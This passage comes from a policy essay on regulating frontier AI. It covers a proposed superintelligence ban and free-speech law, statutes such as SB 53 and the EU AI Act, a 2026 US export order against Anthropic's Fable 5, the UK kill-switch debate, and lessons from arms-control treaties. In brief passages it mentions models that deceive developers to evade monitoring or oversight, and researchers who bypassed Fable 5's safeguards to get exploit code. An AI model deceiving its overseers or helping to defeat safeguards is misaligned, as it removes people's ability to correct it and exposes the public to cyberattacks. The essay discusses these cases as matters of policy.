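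In November Amodei published a second part, with principles for legislation. They include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Legislation matters because a voluntary slowdown ends whenever one company decides it has waited long enough. Competition law is another reason to legislate. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so rivals who agreed to delay better products could face an antitrust suit. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption.

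Miotti overstates the case in objecting that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If safety research can solve the problem of control, two more years make success more likely. If it can't, slowing down only postpones the disaster, and a ban would be the better policy. Nobody knows whether it can, and that is a reason for a prohibition to last until researchers can demonstrate control, rather than for a fixed number of years. It is also a reason to doubt a slowdown that nobody can enforce.

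### Can a law forbid research?

A researcher could challenge a ban as a restriction on free expression. In the United States, the First Amendment protects scientific publication. Courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, which are orders that forbid someone to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

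Nuclear weapons are the nearest thing to an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, information about nuclear weapon design is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without access to secret documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tested this rule in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said that he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it might help a country build the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom to publish, while wrongly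 allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, and he granted a preliminary injunction. The magazine appealed, and in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can cite the case because a federal judge stopped publication on the grounds that the possible harm was catastrophic and irreversible, which is also their argument for a ban. Opponents can respond that no higher court ruled on whether he was right, and that the injunction kept the information secret for less than a year.

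A law against superintelligence could restrict at least three different activities, and the constitutional risk differs greatly between them.

- Training a model in a data centre is mainly conduct, like running a chemical plant. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed laws that restrict expression incidentally if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than necessary. A ban on very large training runs would have a good chance under that test.
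- Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify, because the file is both information and a working machine. American appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression, but they have not settled how far this applies to weights.
- Publishing a paper on a better training method is speech. A ban on such papers would have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint, and a court would ask whether one paper really threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

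British courts would apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits restrictions on expression necessary in a democratic society for purposes including national security. The courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. ControlAI's draft mentions Article 10 in its definition of manipulation, but that passage protects the opinions of people whom an AI has persuaded, not researchers' publications. An academic who published a method designed to make models better at hacking might therefore risk prosecution for facilitating superintelligence. An exemption for publication would reduce that risk but would also leave the methods available to developers in other countries.

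### Is blocking research futile?

At least one promising line of research has stopped, so trying to block research is not always futile, though the Castels thought it would be for superintelligence.

Scientists in Edinburgh announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within a few years many countries had banned the cloning of human babies. Britain did so in 2001, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Negotiations on a worldwide treaty failed because states could not agree on whether to also ban cloning for medical research. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has never passed a federal ban. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby, even though researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018.

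Law was only part of the reason scientists refrained from cloning humans. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so trying the procedure on humans would probably cause many miscarriages and deaths. Few people wanted human clones, no army needed them, and a scientist who tried to make one would have lost the respect of nearly every colleague. Demand for gene-edited babies was a little stronger, and restraint was less complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite Chinese rules against it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but the girls had already been born.

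US export controls on encryption show how legal limits on a technology can fail. Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995, during the investigation, MIT Press published the source code as a book, because the export rules treated printed books differently from software and readers overseas could scan the pages. Businesses also needed encryption for online payments, and the government relaxed most of its controls in 2000.

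Superintelligence is much more like encryption than nuclear weapons in that companies and armies both want it and finished software is easy to copy. But it is currently closer to nuclear weapons in how hard it is to make, because the published methods are of little use without the equipment to apply them. The Castels' claim therefore looks wrong for the next few years, when a government willing to use its powers could stop large training runs on its own territory. The claim becomes more plausible if the necessary equipment shrinks to something a small company can buy, or if a major power decides to keep building.

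## Permitting advanced AI under conditions

Legislatures that have passed laws on frontier AI have so far set conditions on it rather than banning it. The conditions range from publishing a safety plan to obeying a government order to switch a system off, but most of the statutes in force in 2026 impose only the milder ones. The most drastic American intervention that year used export law to take a commercial model offline worldwide.

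### Six steps of control

The lightest condition is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish how it assesses the dangers of its models and its plan for dealing with them. The regulator needs little information beyond which companies the law covers. Even if the law also lets the regulator penalise a company for breaking its plan, the company still decides what to put in it.

Regulators learn what has gone wrong from incident reports. The law has to define an incident and set a reporting deadline, which usually runs from the day the company discovers the incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days. OpenAI did not discover the June break-in at Australia's Medicare portal until August, so such a deadline would have started about two months after the break-in. The definition can matter even more than the deadline. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.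 It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and probably would not have qualified.

An independent audit lets an outsider check whether the plan is adequate and whether employees follow it. Auditors need internal records, interviews with staff and a standard to audit against. If they work under a private contract, the company can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

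Testing before release lets officials examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's description of it. They need time before the launch, plenty of computing power, and preferably a version without its safeguards, since a thief or a clever user may get around those. If they can also refuse permission to release the model, they need a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one. The federal government tests models only with the developer's agreement. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give it exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

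To license a training run, a regulator must judge a system that does not exist yet. The applicant can describe the planned compute, the data and the security of the data centre, and can predict the model's abilities from smaller models, but the predictions may be wrong. American nuclear regulators traditionally dealt with a similar problem by issuing a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. An AI authority could likewise permit a training run, require tests at set points during it, and decide separately whether the company may use the result. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

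A power to suspend or shut down an AI system can apply at any stage, but using it requires the most up-to-date information. An official may have only hours to find out that something is going wrong, which machines are running the system and who can turn them off.

### The main instruments

The table runs roughly from the lightest instrument to the strictest.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop | Maximum penalty | Status |
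|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signature by a company (six have signed) | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | None | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | No licensing or recall power | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
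| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No licensing or recall power | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Enacted, in force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 |
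| US Senate bill S. 2938 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data and weights | No deployment without taking part | None; the minimum is $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |

The penalties for a large company differ widely. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the EU Act. The minimum daily fine under S. 2938 would total $365 million over a year. A single violation of SB 53 would cost the company at most $1 million.

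S. 2938 resembles a licensing law but is weaker. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), the bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system unless the developer takes part in the testing programme and supplies what officials request. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. Officials would report the results to the developer and send Congress a plan that might recommend a licensing system. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

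New York's legislature also went further at first. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the statute close to California's.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose that in January 2027 a company with offices in San Francisco and New York, and revenue of several billion dollars, starts training a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It gives the finished model only to its own researchers, who use it to design the next one.

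The company doesn't need anyone's permission to train the model. California's statute applies once a training run of this size starts, and so does New York's if part of the development takes place there. The company must publish and follow a safety framework. If S. 2938 became law, the company would also have to join the federal programme at this stage. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed the EU's threshold.

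Once the researchers start using the model, SB 53 is the most useful of these laws. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The office can't order the company to stop, and a summary could easily arrive after the model has helped to train its successor.

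S. 2938 would not forbid this use either, because it defines deployment as giving access to the system outside the developer's custody.

European law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. It also says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A model that never reaches the EU market, and that researchers in California use only for research, probably falls outside the Act. This would be much less certain if the model also ran part of a service that the company sold to Europeans.

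The remaining duties arise only at release. California would require the company to publish a report on the model, and the EU's duties on testing and risk reduction would then clearly apply. British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily.

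These laws therefore give officials the least power over a company's use of its best models to help build better ones, which may be the most important use.

### The export order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a few partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version.

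Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

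The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge.

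On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

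The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm identifies several problems with relying on these powers.

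- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud, without receiving the software, was not an export. Fable 5's customers used it in just this way.
- A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
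- The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the order aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended less than three weeks after they began, too soon to show how far that authority extends.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own office. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell Americans from foreigners. But the restriction on foreign employees did give the government a way to interrupt the use of a model inside the company that made it, which the statutes in the table do not. It would not have interrupted internal use at a developer with only American staff.

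The government was meanwhile influencing releases without issuing orders, which in practice amounted to a licensing system with no published criteria. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and began with a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

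Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, likewise wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Their criticism is persuasive, although the episode also showed that a government can take a frontier model offline within hours if one company controls every copy.

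### The shutdown power that Britain rejected

In May 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create an emergency power to shut down AI systems. Eleven MPs supported the amendment. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how the power would work.

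The Secretary of State could order the shutdown of an AI system, or of the whole data centre running it, if the system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment in advance and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give an operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, the operator could restart the data centre only after taking measures to reduce the risk and starting to monitor for further incidents.

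This procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic faced, but the notice and the court challenge could take too long to stop a system that was spreading quickly. A law could let the minister act at once and have a judge review the order within a few days. It would also need to make closing a whole data centre a last resort, since a hospital or bank may depend on other servers in the building.

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version in the House of Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he stressed ministers would use it only as a last resort. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing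 them elsewhere. The government preferred to rely on companies' responsibility for safe development, the AI Security Institute's work and stronger cyber defences.

The government is right that a British minister can't switch off a model running in Virginia, but its argument is much weaker for models running in British data centres. A power to switch those off would be useful even if it didn't reach models abroad. The amendment's main weakness is that a minister can only act on a danger that somebody has noticed and traced to particular machines. Even OpenAI apparently learned of the Hugging Face attack only from the victim.

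Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but warned that reliance on foreign technology companies already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. For example, the American order had just cut off Fable 5's British users along with everyone else.

On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Britain could find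 it hard to enforce an inspection in California, but most developers would probably cooperate rather than risk their British business.

Others in the Lords wanted stronger institutions. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, which the government opposed.

### Ten gaps and a proposed regulator

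In November 2026 the House of Commons committee responsible for business, innovation, science and trade published *Guardrails for Growth*. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists the ten weaknesses in British safeguards that the committee wants ministers to address.

- The law does not define unacceptable harms or risk thresholds.
- Officials have no statutory power to get access to models.
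- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment are insufficient.
- High-risk systems need no independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment.
- Companies have no duty to report incidents and near misses.
- Officials lack powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
- Safeguards are insufficient for models whose release nobody can reverse.
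- Liability rules and routes to redress are inadequate.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. According to SCL, this regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt high-risk training runs and tests, hold back or forbid a release, and shut down services with uncontrollable risks. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

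These powers would close much of the gap if Britain applied them to the company in the earlier example. The regulator could stop the training run itself, and the committee insists that safeguards must apply during development as well as after deployment. But the company would also have to announce large runs in advance, so that the regulator knew about them in time to stop them.

The proposal would not require general licensing, since developers could proceed until the regulator intervened. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, came closer to licensing by suggesting that high-risk systems might need approval before release or deployment, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Both committees can only make recommendations. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which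 he will chair. It is a forum for ministers, not a regulator.

### Objections to conditional control

The simplest objection is cost. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that a company with billions of dollars can absorb expensive independent testing far more easily than a small one, so strict rules may protect the companies they are meant to restrain. OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop, and wants them to focus on the largest developers. California already does this for most duties through a revenue threshold of $500 million. But an exempt small company could produce something just as dangerous if it bought enough computing power or greatly improved an existing model. Duties based on capability would cover such a company, and public money could pay for its tests.

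Capture is harder to prevent. A regulator may come to serve the companies it supervises, because it hires their former employees and hopes to keep their cooperation, or it may serve a government that wants to reward friends. The Fable 5 order shows a further danger. It began with a report from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a licensing authority would regularly receive complaints from companies that gain when a rival's product is taken off the market. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would make such complaints less effective. The Commons committee also wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute to supply technical evidence and the regulator to enforce the result. A company would then have to influence three bodies, although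 a determined minister could still influence all of them.

Critics of licensing also worry about delay. Anthropic warned that treating a narrow way around a model's safeguards as grounds for recall would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer, because nobody can make safeguards perfect. Delay also harms people, including those who would have used the model to repair software before criminals attacked it. A statutory deadline would help. Under American merger law, companies report large mergers and usually wait 30 days, after which they may proceed unless the authorities have asked for more information. The same default would suit an ordinary new model, but if a model has already shown a dangerous ability in testing, its developer should have to wait for a decision.

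The most serious objection is that regulators depend on evidence from the companies. Aviation has one of the most experienced licensing systems in the world, yet Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have less experience and would oversee a product that even its makers understand poorly. The committee heard that AI companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Former employees also told the committee that contractual restrictions and financial pressures discourage staff from raising concerns.

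A regulator can reduce this dependence by running its own tests, taking original records instead of summaries, interviewing engineers without their managers and comparing the company's account with the data centre's. Protecting whistleblowers also helps, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false. All of this requires inspectors who know which records to ask for, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. The AI Security Institute employs some of these people, but it has to compete with the developers for staff.

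## What arms-control treaties have achieved, and why

States that limit each other's weapons have much the same problem as an AI regulator, because the other side holds most of the evidence about whether it is complying. Arms control means agreements between states that limit the research, production, possession or use of weapons. Some keep states from acquiring a technology, some forbid making or owning a weapon, some cap how many a state may have, and some only forbid its use.

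### Access to technology: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire any, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They must also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

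Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants. Each state declares what material it has. Inspectors weigh and sample it, install seals and cameras, and then calculate a material balance for each plant.

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should hold 210 kg. If inspectors find 209 kg, the missing kilogram is probably a measurement error, and it is well below the 8 kg or so that the agency assumes a first bomb takes. But a large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg a year. An error of 1% would amount to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so the agency has to rely much more on its cameras and seals.

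Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally checked little beyond what states declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places too, but only in states that have accepted it.

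President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs as a non-member, dismantled them and joined in 1991. North Korea is the only state that has joined as a non-nuclear state and later acquired the bomb. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to want the bomb.

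The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that there were 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian.

The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under safeguards. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

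Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to disputes over a single regional issue and thinks the conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty's obligations continue whether or not a conference adopts a text. But the attacks on Iran could damage the treaty's bargain if other governments conclude that admitting inspectors does not protect a site from bombing, or even helps an enemy find it.

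### Production and possession: chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Some of the chemicals used in these weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals intended for purposes it does not permit, and sets stricter controls on the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses.

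Parties must declare their weapons and relevant factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to chemical plants. If one party suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, which the other has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may cover unrelated equipment and papers, but must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

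No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal how it learned of the suspicious site, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing there.

The routine system has achieved a great deal. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes, although the original deadline was 2007. That total excludes any weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but UN-backed investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a few months after Russia had destroyed the last of its declared weapons.

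The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

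States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### Numbers: New START

New START, in force from February 2011, let the United States and Russia keep nuclear weapons but limited how many they could have ready for use. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026).

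A limit on warheads needs a rule for counting them. Each deployed missile counted as the number of warheads on it, but each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would have found none to count.

Suppose a state had 400 missiles with one warhead each, 240 missiles with four each and 60 bombers. Its official total, which counts each bomber as one warhead, would be 400 + 960 + 60 = 1,420, below the limit. If each bomber could carry 16 weapons, the number actually available would be 2,320. Both governments understood this, but they accepted the less accurate count because it was the one they could check.

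Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened its front end, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). NPR reports that each side had an estimated 12,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War.

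Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump declined to extend its limits, called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a modernised treaty. He also wants China to take part. China has less reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

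The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Use: blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. It forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover a range-finder that blinds someone by accident and includes no inspections. A Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon that year, but no army had used one widely, and none is known to have done so since.

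Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that they may still use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, which are nearly as useful in battle.

Countries may leave an arms-control treaty when the weapon it bans becomes more valuable to them. Parties to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

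### Military value and horror

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a treaty is more likely to succeed if states want it and can make it work. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value compared with its "horribleness", which includes unnecessary suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising international politics. Whether they can make it work depends on how clear the rules are, whether states can obey them and check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

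Their best evidence is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else deters an enemy so well. Most states have given up chemical weapons, even though, as CNAS notes, gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks that impair their sight, breathing and aim.

Two failures suggest that arms control depends on workable rules. Before the First World War, states banned only projectiles that released poison gas, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided attacking each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides abandoned their restraint.

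Legal form seems to matter less than fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

The theory explains past treaties better than it could have predicted them, because people often decide how horrible a weapon is for reasons that have little to do with suffering. CNAS concedes that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him. Military value is easier to judge in advance, and the withdrawals from the landmine treaty are roughly what one would expect from the theory.

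### What inspections give away

Inspectors can confirm that a state is complying with an arms-control treaty, but what else they learn can make that state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk, more than fear of cheating, explains why arms control is rare. No deal is possible unless some level of access lets inspectors detect cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

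The detection requirement can be written as an inequality. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a state will keep its promise not to arm if

[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is the value saved by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse, all of which could go to rewarding a state for keeping its promise. G is what the state would gain by arming successfully instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

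If p = 0.2, S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 11. If satellites and spies detect 20% of failed attempts, the left side is 7.2, which is less than 11, so the state cheats. If inspections raise detection to 60%, the left side rises to 13.6 and the state complies. But inspections may also show the other side what to attack. That side could then be better off attacking than keeping the deal, and a government that expects this will refuse the inspections.

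Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three cases that account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over two centuries.

- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 war because it believed that the United States would exploit them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003.
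- Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on arms without them. The most successful agreement limited only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor.
- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where these would reveal little else.

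Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Under New START, covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. Where the trade-off is severe, the reason may sometimes be only that nobody has yet invented a suitable method.

### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every military technology has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* argues that the obstacles to arms control depend on two properties of a technology. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. The two properties give four combinations.

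| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range ballistic missiles) | States avoid close inspections but can manage without them (warships, aircraft) |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | States need close inspections and can accept them (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with almost no agreements (drones, cyber weapons, satellites) |

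Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, covering every kind of weapon and weapon platform they identified in the modern era, and found that states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Chemical weapons are an awkward case, because few military units handle them but the chemical industry is widespread. States still accepted inspections of that industry, with rules to protect its secrets.

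### Do treaties change what states do?

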